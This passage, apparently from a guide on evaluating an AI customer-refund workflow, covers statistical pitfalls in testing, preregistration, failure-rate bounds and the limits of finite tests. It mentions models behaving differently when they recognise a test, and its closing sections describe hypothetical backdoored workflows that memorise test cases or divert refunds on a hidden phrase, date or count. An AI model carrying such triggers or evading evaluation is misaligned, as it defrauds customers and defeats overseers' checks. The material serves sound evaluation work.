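This substandard workflow therefore passes a single test about a third of the time. If the shop runs the test five times and reports the best result, the chance of passing rises to 1 − (1 − 0.334)⁵ ≈ 0.87. Other choices made during or after the test have similar effects.

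| What the tester does | Chance that the 88% workflow passes |
|---|---|
| Runs 100 trials once | 33% |
| Also looks after 50 trials, and stops there if at least 45 have passed | 51% |
| Drops up to five failed trials | 78% |
| Runs the test five times and reports the best result | 87% |
| Rewords each failed request and tries it once more | Over 99.9% |

A tester can inflate the pass rate by dropping failed trials for reasons that seem sound. If the workflow fails 14 of 100 trials, its pass rate is 86%. If the tester then removes five of the failures because the customers' messages were unclear, the rate rises to 86 out of 95, or 90.5%. Those five messages may have been unclear, but the tester never checked for unclear messages among the 86 passes.

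Rewording and retrying failed requests raises the score even when the new wording is no better. Each failed request gets a second attempt with an 88% chance of success, so only 0.12², or about 1.4%, of requests still count as failures. Retrying would help much less if the workflow always failed on the same requests.

The tester can also change the grader. Suppose the grader's instructions require each reply to give a refund date, and seven trials fail because the reply says only "soon". Deleting that requirement turns all seven into passes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* warns that this danger is acute for language models because most of the criteria are written in ordinary language and are easy to reword.

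A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under the shop's lower-bound rule, a workflow with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of being accepted in one test. If the shop takes the best of five tests, the chance is 23%.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change an experiment's result. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring and others showed the reverse, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which ones to publish.

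Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying settings until one works. This reply applies to the shop, since repeating 100 trials costs at most $1,500 at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run, while the shop puts the cost of delaying a good workflow at $10,000.

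The evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than experiments that were not preregistered. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. Vaccaro gives no such comparison for AI experiments.

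### Repairing the workflow against the same cases

After a failed test, the developers should study the failures and fix their causes, but rerunning the same cases and counting the result toward acceptance is a problem.

Suppose the workflow has 200 faults, each of which always spoils a different 0.06% of requests, for a total failure rate of 12%. Each fault has a 16.5% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300 requests (1 − 0.9994³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.165), so the test reveals about 33 of them. The developers repair all 33 perfectly. The workflow now passes all 300 of the same requests, but 167 faults remain, and its true pass rate has risen only from 88% to about 90%.

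The test cases have become training cases, because their results guided the repairs. On a fresh random sample of 300 requests, the repaired workflow would fail about 30 times, which accurately reflects its reliability. The old cases are still useful for checking that a repaired fault hasn't returned.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to separate their cases from the start. It suggests exploring with two to five items, adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final test, after all adjustments are complete. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and having enough items in each group matters more. The shop can easily draw new normal cases from its 50,000 requests a month, but new adversarial campaigns are harder to obtain because each needs a tester with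 a fresh idea.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of accepting a bad version, even when each attempt is tested on fresh cases. If the developers submit five versions in a row, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and the shop tests each on new requests, the chance that at least one is accepted is again 23%. A limit of five attempts, each with a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a bad version, would keep the total chance just under 5%.

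*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes testing on a new model, rather than on new cases, to reduce p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). Researchers finalize their procedure using current models and register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't adjust their prompts to suit that model in advance.

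Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The correct share was presumably zero because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the second, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

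Thomas and colleagues studied 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. When they repeated successful hacks on the next model released, 73.9% failed in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

They also followed their own protocol, registering the plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model released after that was Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had worked as hacks on the previous model, six failed on the new one. With only seven configurations, this result would be compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 48%, even if the configurations were independent. In the larger comparison, over a quarter of the hacks still worked on the next model.

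The shop can't use this protocol directly, because it needs to evaluate the version it will release, not a later model. It can apply the same idea to its cases, so its plan draws the normal requests from the two weeks after the plan's date, because nobody can fit the workflow to messages that customers haven't written yet. During those weeks, clerks handle the real requests as usual, and the workflow handles copies.

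### Stopping early without cheating

A tester who stops as soon as the score looks good accepts too many bad workflows. In the 88% example, one extra look after 50 trials raised the chance of a pass from 33% to 51%. A sequential test avoids this by requiring stronger evidence to stop early.

For its normal cases, the shop can again treat a 90% workflow as bad and a 95% workflow as good, and allow about a 5% chance of either mistake. It tracks how many times more probable the results are from the good workflow than from the bad one. Each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. The shop accepts the workflow when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

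Logarithms turn this into a score. The workflow starts at zero, gains 1 point for each pass and loses 12.8 points for each failure. The shop accepts it at +54.5 points and rejects it at −54.5.

| Failures so far | Accept after this many trials | Reject if the failures come within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 83 | – |
| 5 | 124 | 14 trials |
| 10 | 193 | 83 trials |

By the standard approximation, the test takes about 160 trials on average for a good workflow and 130 for a bad one, compared with about 290 for a fixed plan. A single test can still run much longer, especially if the workflow's true pass rate is between 90% and 95%. The plan therefore needs a maximum, such as 600 trials, after which the result is inconclusive.

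The requests also have to come in random order. If the easy ones came first, the score could reach +54.5 before the workflow received a hard one. The shop has to choose between the fixed and the sequential plan before testing starts. A tester who switches to the sequential plan because the first 60 trials went well is choosing the plan after seeing results.

Stopping early to reject is safer. Once the workflow has taken a prohibited action, no later result can change the failure to a pass, so the shop can stop without making a wrong acceptance more likely.

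Some plans need rules for how early results change the later stages, as well as a stopping rule. Vaccaro accepts such designs, provided the researcher writes the rules first. For example, one rule might be to use harder questions from a reserve set in the main test if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this practice a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 9(8) requires testing before a system goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

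The provision specifies the measure and the threshold, but not exclusions, stopping rules or repeated attempts. A provider could set a threshold in advance, run the test five times, report the best result, and still argue that it had complied with the provision as written. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers may assess their own compliance if they keep extensive technical documentation. They expect the European standard being prepared on accuracy and robustness to guide procedure but leave the hard choices about acceptable performance to providers.

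The duty doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules. It left the text of Article 9 unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

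The date for the first group was originally August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect six days earlier, on July 27. In general, systems already in use on the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit how Article 9 applies to some products where other EU law gives at least equal protection. A refund workflow would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would be choosing to fix its thresholds before testing.

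In the United States, the relevant guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. No final version appears to have followed, and the International Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the NIST draft advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. Both belong in a plan written before testing, but an evaluator could document them without setting a pass mark. Neither Smith's summary nor Princeton University's detailed comment on the draft mentions preregistration.

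*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a more complete procedure. Before collecting data, a team sets its goals, methods and analysis, and submits the plan to a time-stamped repository. The team then explains every departure from the plan in its final report. Carro and colleagues consider the procedure especially useful for small and medium-sized teams. One of their six worked examples is a customer service agent.

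### When the plan turns out to be wrong

No plan can list every possible failure. Suppose a trial ends with the correct $80 refund, but the workflow has also forwarded the customer's complaint, including a description of an injury, to the lamp's manufacturer. The shop never listed this harm, so the grader records a pass because the ledger is correct and the message didn't go to another customer.

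The plan should state that an unforeseen serious failure can always block release, even if the workflow has met every threshold. Reviewers should be free to reject a workflow after seeing the results, but not to accept one that missed a threshold, because only the freedom to accept can let a bad workflow through.

This does make it easier to reject a good workflow, and a manager who dislikes the project could call any odd reply serious. The shop can reduce that risk by naming the person who decides and requiring a written account of the harm. After the repair, the shop adds the harm to its list, writes cases for it, and specifies a new test before running it.

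Vaccaro allows researchers to depart from a plan if they disclose and justify the change. This answers another objection, that a rigid plan keeps testers from acting on what they learn. Testers often discover halfway through that part of the plan was a mistake. The τ-bench graders, for example, rejected correct solutions. The shop records each departure, called a deviation, with its date and reason.

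Suppose the workflow passes 273 of the 300 normal trials, which is inconclusive under the shop's rules. The testers then find that the ledger script rejects refunds split between a card and a gift card, although the policy allows them. They correct the script and regrade all 300 trials, because an error in the script could have produced false passes as well as false failures. Nine failures become passes and two passes become failures, so the number of passes rises to 280, one more than the workflow needs.

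The shop should report both totals. The correction may be right, but the testers went looking for it after a disappointing result, and it changed the verdict. A sensible rule for the plan is that a deviation can turn a result into a pass only if the workflow also passes a fresh test with the corrected grader. This rule will delay some good workflows, because each fresh test takes another 300 trials.

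Testers can also explore the results. If they notice that many failures involve messages in Spanish, they should say so, and the developers can start work on the problem at once. But someone who compares enough groups will usually find one that looks bad by chance. Vaccaro recommends labelling such findings as exploratory and confirming them in a new preregistered study.

Fixing a threshold before testing does little against developers who aim at it. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI evaluation applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Some aiming is welcome, such as when a developer raises the pass rate by making the workflow pay more refunds correctly, as the shop wanted. Changes are harmful when they raise the score without improving the work, for example by adding an instruction that handles only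 one test message.

The shop can make such changes less useful by publishing the threshold and hiding the counted cases. The permitted near-misses also help, since a workflow that simply refuses more requests will do worse on them. Neither measure gives the developers a reason to keep improving a workflow they already expect to pass. The shop can give them one by setting a higher target, such as 97%.

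## How much a run of passed tests shows

Suppose the refund workflow meets the limits set before testing. It takes no prohibited action in the 300 trials that give it a reason to take one, and none of the 40 attack campaigns succeeds. To calculate how often the workflow could still do harm in real use, the shop has to assume that the trials are independent and that they match the conditions it cares about. The results alone can't confirm either assumption.

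### The zero-failure bound

If the workflow takes a prohibited action with probability q in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

For 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%. The shop receives about 1,000 requests a month that press for a prohibited action, so it could still have about ten breaches a month. For 40 failed campaigns, the bound is 7.2%, so about one serious attacker in 14 could still succeed.

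| Clean trials | Upper bound | Breaches still possible among 1,000 such requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.1, or about one a year |

The bound means that a workflow with a failure rate above 0.99% would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.99%, because that probability also depends on what the shop knew before the test. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

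The shop would get a misleadingly low bound if it counted irrelevant trials or treated dependent attempts as separate trials. Across all 860 trials the bound would be 0.35%, but most of the other 560 gave the workflow no reason to take a prohibited action. Counting each of the 4,000 attempts in the campaigns as a trial would lower the bound for attacks from 7.2% to 0.075%, but attempts within a campaign depend on one another. The bound for a single task is higher because it rests on fewer trials, such as 2.0% for the 150 trials in the payment cell.

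### How far a clean result should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio, which compares a result's probability from a bad system and from a good one, also shows how much the shop should learn from a clean run. Kaur calculates it as follows:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − bad rate) ÷ (1 − good rate)]ⁿ

In Kaur's examples, a good workflow causes harm half as often as a bad one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. If a bad workflow takes a prohibited action in 1% of trials and a good one in 0.5%, a bad workflow is 0.22 times as likely as a good one to pass 300 trials without a prohibited action. A manager who began with even odds should now think there is an 18% chance that the workflow is bad. The same clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86 and the chance is still 46%.

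The two workflows are hard to tell apart because the good one still takes prohibited actions at half the bad one's rate. If the good workflow never took one, the ratio for a bad rate of 1% after 300 passed tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

Kaur then works backwards to find the lowest bad rate at which a feasible test can be informative, meaning that a clean result brings the likelihood ratio down to a chosen target.

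boundary ≈ −ln(target ratio) ÷ [affordable trials × (1 − good rate ÷ bad rate)]

Kaur proves that when the number of trials is limited, clean trials can reach the target above this boundary but not below it, however varied the prompts are. With at most 100,000 trials and a target of 0.5, which means halving the odds that the system is bad, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. If the shop could run 2,000 trials and wanted to cut the odds to a fifth, its boundary would be 0.16%, or about 1 in 620.

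A clean run below the boundary is still weak evidence, because it shifts the odds a little. The theorems assume a fixed grading rule and roughly independent trials. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm falls below the boundary, since nobody has reliable rates for the rarest harms.

Kaur also tabulates the probability that a system with a given harm rate passes without a single observed harm, and calls this false certification.

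| True harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur examined eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items each. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of falsely certifying a system below 5% when its harm rate is 1%, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1%. Kaur concludes that such tests work well for common harms and poorly for rare ones, and that calling them worthless is an overreaction.

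The share of certified systems that are bad depends both on these percentages and on how many bad systems enter testing. If developers submitted only harmless systems, none of the certificates would be false.

### A clean result against one observed failure

Kaur finds that the harm rate determines whether one failure is more informative than any number of passes, though people often assume it always is. The table shows how two possible results of a 520-trial test change the odds that the system is bad. As before, a good system's harm rate is half that of a bad one.

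| Bad rate | No harm in 520 trials | One harm in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odds fall 13.7-fold | Odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | Odds fall 3.7-fold | Odds fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.1% | Odds fall 1.3-fold | Odds rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | Odds fall 1.03-fold | Odds rise 1.9-fold |

The two results carry equal weight at a bad rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence.

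If a bad system causes harm in 1% of trials, it would cause about five harms in 520 trials, and a good one would cause between two and three, so seeing exactly one harm is evidence that the system is good. The bad system's rate has to be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single harm to count against the system and a clean result to count more strongly in its favor.

None of this is a reason for the shop to relax its limit of zero prohibited actions. As Kaur also notes, testers can prove that the system is capable of a harmful result by reproducing it, but they can't rule one out with any number of clean trials.

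### Positive controls

The same formula applies to attack campaigns, where the two rates are the chances that a campaign succeeds against a bad workflow and against a good one. In an invented example from Kaur, these are 90% and 10%. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11, which cuts the odds that the workflow is bad by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results.

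If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against good and bad workflows alike, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, and a failed attack is no evidence either way. For example, a tester who logs in with a staff password and changes the payee account directly would succeed against almost any workflow. If the attempt fails one day because the password has expired, the shop learns nothing about its own workflow. A small difference in success rates provides little evidence. With rates of 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one campaign in the first example.

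The shop therefore needs to know more than the success rate that developers usually report for an attack. It also needs to know how the attack performs against a system with a known weakness, called a positive control. The deliberately unprotected copy of the workflow can serve as one. If attackers change the payee account in 18 of 20 campaigns against the copy, their success rate against that weakness is about 90%. To estimate the rate against a safe system, the shop can run the same campaigns against a copy that it has good reason to consider safe. Kaur admits that this rate is harder to obtain, and suggests using a cautiously high figure.

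An unprotected copy is easier to break than a workflow with one hidden weakness. If attackers would succeed against the workflow with the hidden weakness in only 20% of campaigns, and against a good workflow in 10%, a failed campaign would have a likelihood ratio of 0.89 instead of 0.11. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the control overstate how much the attack reveals. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often attacks on those models succeed.

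### Related cases count for less

Suppose a tester built the 300 prohibited-action trials from 12 basic stories, writing 25 versions of each. If the workflow handles one version of the closed-bank-account story correctly, it will probably handle another, so testing a second version adds less information than testing a new story.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within groups

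With 25 cases per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 300 by 3.4 leaves about 88 effective trials. If the correlation were 1, so that every version of a story had the same outcome, the shop would have only 12 effective trials and an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

Putting 88 into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 3.3%, but Kaur considers this a rough shortcut and prefers a model in which each group has its own failure rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives the shop a bound of about 2.0%. This is still twice the 0.99% bound for independent trials, and allows about 20 breaches a month instead of ten.

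Repeated runs of the same case raise a similar problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported there that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users than the rate per prompt.

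Whether grouping matters depends on what the shop wants to know. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough runs of the 12 stories, the shop could make the first estimate as precise as it liked. More runs would improve the second much less, because the choice of stories would still be a source of error.

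Two test sets with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. In NIST's analysis, a group of models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Their results varied less from run to run on the table problems than on the logic problems, but more from problem to problem. For a set like the table problems, a tester gains more from adding questions than from repeating them.

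### Graders that miss failures

The zero-failure bound covers only failures that the grader detects. To bound the true failure rate, the shop divides that bound by the share of failures the grader catches. If the grader catches only half of the prohibited actions, a clean result bounds the detected rate at 0.99% and the true rate at 1.99%.

The shop can estimate that share by planting failures. It might run 20 trials with a program that changes the payee account in different ways, including changing it and then restoring it. If the grader catches all 20, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 86% of such failures. The bound on prohibited actions then rises from 0.99% to about 1.2%. Each calculation could be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is only about 90%.

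Planted failures show only how well the grader detects the kinds of failure the shop planted. For example, the script that searches replies for other customers' details catches none of the leaks worded in general terms, so no number of clean trials can put a bound on the rate of such leaks.

Reanalysing the same grades can't fix the problem, because they don't show which breaches the grader missed, but a better grader can. If the shop replaces a grader that catches half of all breaches with one that catches nearly all of them, it needs only about half as many clean trials for the same bound.

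### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund workflow. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether testing could show that aircraft software has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

They treated the software as a black box, which means that testers see only its inputs and outputs. Each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the system receives K inputs an hour for t hours:

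probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A control system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so p must be about 3 in a quadrillion (2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵). Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, they would need to run the copies for about three times as long without a failure.

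One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment with one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million and their failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A shop that had three AI models check every refund would have the same problem, particularly if the models were closely related.

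Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They point out that someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

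The refund workflow is close to this exception, because many copies can run at once and the shop's target is much less strict. If a trial takes one minute, 100 copies could complete the 29,956 trials in five hours. But at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run, the trials would cost about $150,000 to $450,000, and a clerk who spent two minutes on each reply would need about 1,000 hours. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean trials.

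### What earlier evidence adds

Butler and Finelli's calculation uses only test results, but the shop knows other things about its workflow, such as whether its engineers have removed the tool that changes payee accounts. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this approach to the same problem. Strigini built on that work with Zhao, Salako and colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They accept that some reliability targets are too high for any feasible amount of failure-free testing to support on its own, so other evidence is also needed.

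A vague prior doesn't help much. If the shop treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing, then after 300 clean trials, the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 301 ÷ 601, or about 50%. The chance that a month with 1,000 such requests has no breach is 301 ÷ 1,301, or about 23%.

A precise prior causes a different problem, because few people can justify a probability for every possible rate. With few or no failures in the data, the details they invent can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000". It then considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the least favourable answer. For a clean run, that answer is:

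least confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p is the failure rate the shop wants to rule out. In the worst case, a good workflow only just meets the goal and a bad one has a failure rate just above p, where it is most likely to pass the tests.

The table applies the method to prohibited actions, with a goal of 1 in 10,000. The last column uses a related result from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

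| Prior confidence in the goal | Least confidence in a rate below 1% after 300 clean trials | Clean trials for 95% confidence in a rate below 0.1% | Least chance of no breach in the next 1,000 requests after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 830 | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 3,270 | 63% |
| 10% | 69% | 5,710 | 23% |

Without a prior, the shop needs 2,995 clean trials to bound the rate at 0.1%. Good earlier evidence can therefore eliminate most of the testing, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

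The last column needs its own calculation because the worst case depends on the claim. If the shop reused the worst case for the failure rate, it would put the chance of a month without a breach at 90% instead of 86%. Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute", and Zhao and colleagues show that such reuse always gives an overly optimistic result.

### How far the conclusion rests on the prior

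Lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 10% raises the number of trials in the refund example almost sevenfold, so the shop must be able to defend the confidence it starts with. This method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however many clean trials the shop runs. If the shop's earlier evidence concerns a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million clean trials won't justify a claim of 1 in 100,000.

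*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists possible grounds for the prior, including independent test results, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. It recommends structured interviews with experts to turn this evidence into a probability, and repeating the calculation if several values are defensible. The shop might reasonably be 90% confident about payee accounts, because engineers can inspect the code that blocks a change. No similar code blocks a revealing sentence in a reply, so the shop should use a lower probability there.

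A single failure can undo the benefit of a strong prior, and how much of that benefit is lost depends on what the shop records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. An assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred could regain the lost confidence after enough failure-free operation. One who knew the type of failure sometimes needed about 1,000 times as much. If the assessor's earlier evidence allowed for a good monitor that never made that type of error, no amount was enough, because in the worst case the failure ruled out the monitor being good. The shop should therefore record changed accounts and revealed data separately, even though either one blocks release.

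The prior also has to cover doubts about the tests themselves. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated. As passed tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. A long run of passes can occur because the software is reliable, because the tests are too easy, or because the grader misses failures.

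A simplified version shows why. Suppose the shop is 90% sure that its workflow is good, with a breach rate of 0.01%. It sees a 9.5% chance that the workflow is bad, with a 1% breach rate and a working grader, and a 0.5% chance that the workflow is equally bad but the grader never reports a breach. After 1,000 trials with no reported breach, the shop's confidence that the workflow is good rises to 99.4%. After 50,000, it is only 55%, because even a good workflow should have had about five breaches by then.

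The fall happens because the good workflow in this example has a breach rate above zero. If the shop had reason to believe that breaches were impossible, a long clean run would be less suspicious, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this. The shop can also test whether the grader is missing breaches by planting a few among the trials and checking that it reports them.

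## Why no finite test set can establish universal safety

Suppose the refund workflow passes every trial and the managers want to tell customers that it is safe. That would be a universal safety claim, meaning that the system will do no unacceptable harm on any input in any circumstances. The bounds on the workflow's failure rate don't support this claim, because they allow for rare failures and apply only to requests like those in the tests. No finite set of tests can establish it, however carefully chosen.

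### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A universal safety claim covers every input, every state of the system and every circumstance in which it might run.
2. Tests observe only finitely many of these.
3. To get from the tested cases to the untested ones, a tester needs a linking assumption, which is a premise that connects behaviour in the tests to behaviour outside them.
4. The test results alone can't establish that assumption.

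It follows that the test results alone can't establish the claim.

A claim about every case is much easier to refute than to confirm. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write the safety of a program P as follows (Π₁ is logicians' label for a statement about all cases, and Σ₁ for a statement that some case exists):

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

Universal safety means that for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. A single violation refutes this claim, but a passed test confirms it for only one x and one s. An AI workflow may also act differently the next time it receives the same input, so a passed test doesn't establish safety even for that input.

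The shop's matrix has 860 trials. Even if every customer message had exactly 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10³⁰⁰ possible messages. Almost all of them would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to test, and each could be combined with different order records, tool failures and earlier conversations.

The shop needs a linking assumption because a safe workflow and an unsafe one could produce the same test results. One workflow might never take a prohibited action. Another might behave identically in all 860 trials but change the payee account when a message mentions a funeral, and none of the test messages mention one. The shop can't tell from the results which workflow it has, so it has to assume that the workflow treats messages about funerals like the messages in the tests.

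The shop could check this by adding messages about funerals. That would expose this fault, but another workflow could pass the larger set and fail when a message mentions a flood. Each new test removes one case from the untested group, and the shop still needs an assumption about the rest. Earlier workflows that passed the shop's tests and went on to behave well are also finitely many cases, and they are evidence about the new workflow only if it resembles them.

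The last premise includes the word "alone" because other evidence, such as an engineer's finding that no tool can write to the payee accounts table, can support a linking assumption.

### Dijkstra's multiplier and Hume's bread

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who remarked in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. He based the remark on a calculation about a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years.

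The computer would carry out almost none of those multiplications in its working life, but its users still needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Likewise, the shop will receive only about 600,000 requests a year, but it doesn't know which ones.

Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, so people have to use what they know of its internal structure. The shop's engineers can do this for the payment service, whose code they can read, but not yet for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

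The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in the 18th century. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has nourished them before, and Hume asked what justifies this step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic doesn't justify it, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Past experience doesn't either, because any argument from it already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The fourth premise applies the same reasoning to tests.

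Kang and Kim find similar circular reasoning in statistics. Statisticians often assume that their data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If a machine relies on this assumption to show that its estimates will approach the true probability, it has assumed something about all the data it hasn't seen. The shop's failure-rate bounds depend on the same assumption, so the shop can't use them to justify it.

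### Systems that pass and still do harm

A workflow could be safe only on the tested inputs. Suppose it contains a list of the 860 test situations and handles each one correctly, but pays every other claim no matter who makes it. It would pass the whole matrix. Fresh random requests would expose this fault at once, which is a good reason to use them, but they would probably miss a fault that affects only one rare input. For example, a dishonest programmer might make the workflow pay any claim that contains a certain sequence of eight words. With 1,000 common words, there are 10²⁴ such sequences, so random tests would almost certainly never include the one the programmer chose.

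Some systems behave well until a certain date. Someone who tampers with the workflow could set it to start diverting refunds on January 1. Testers can move the test clock forward to catch this, but the trigger might be the ten-thousandth refund instead of a date.

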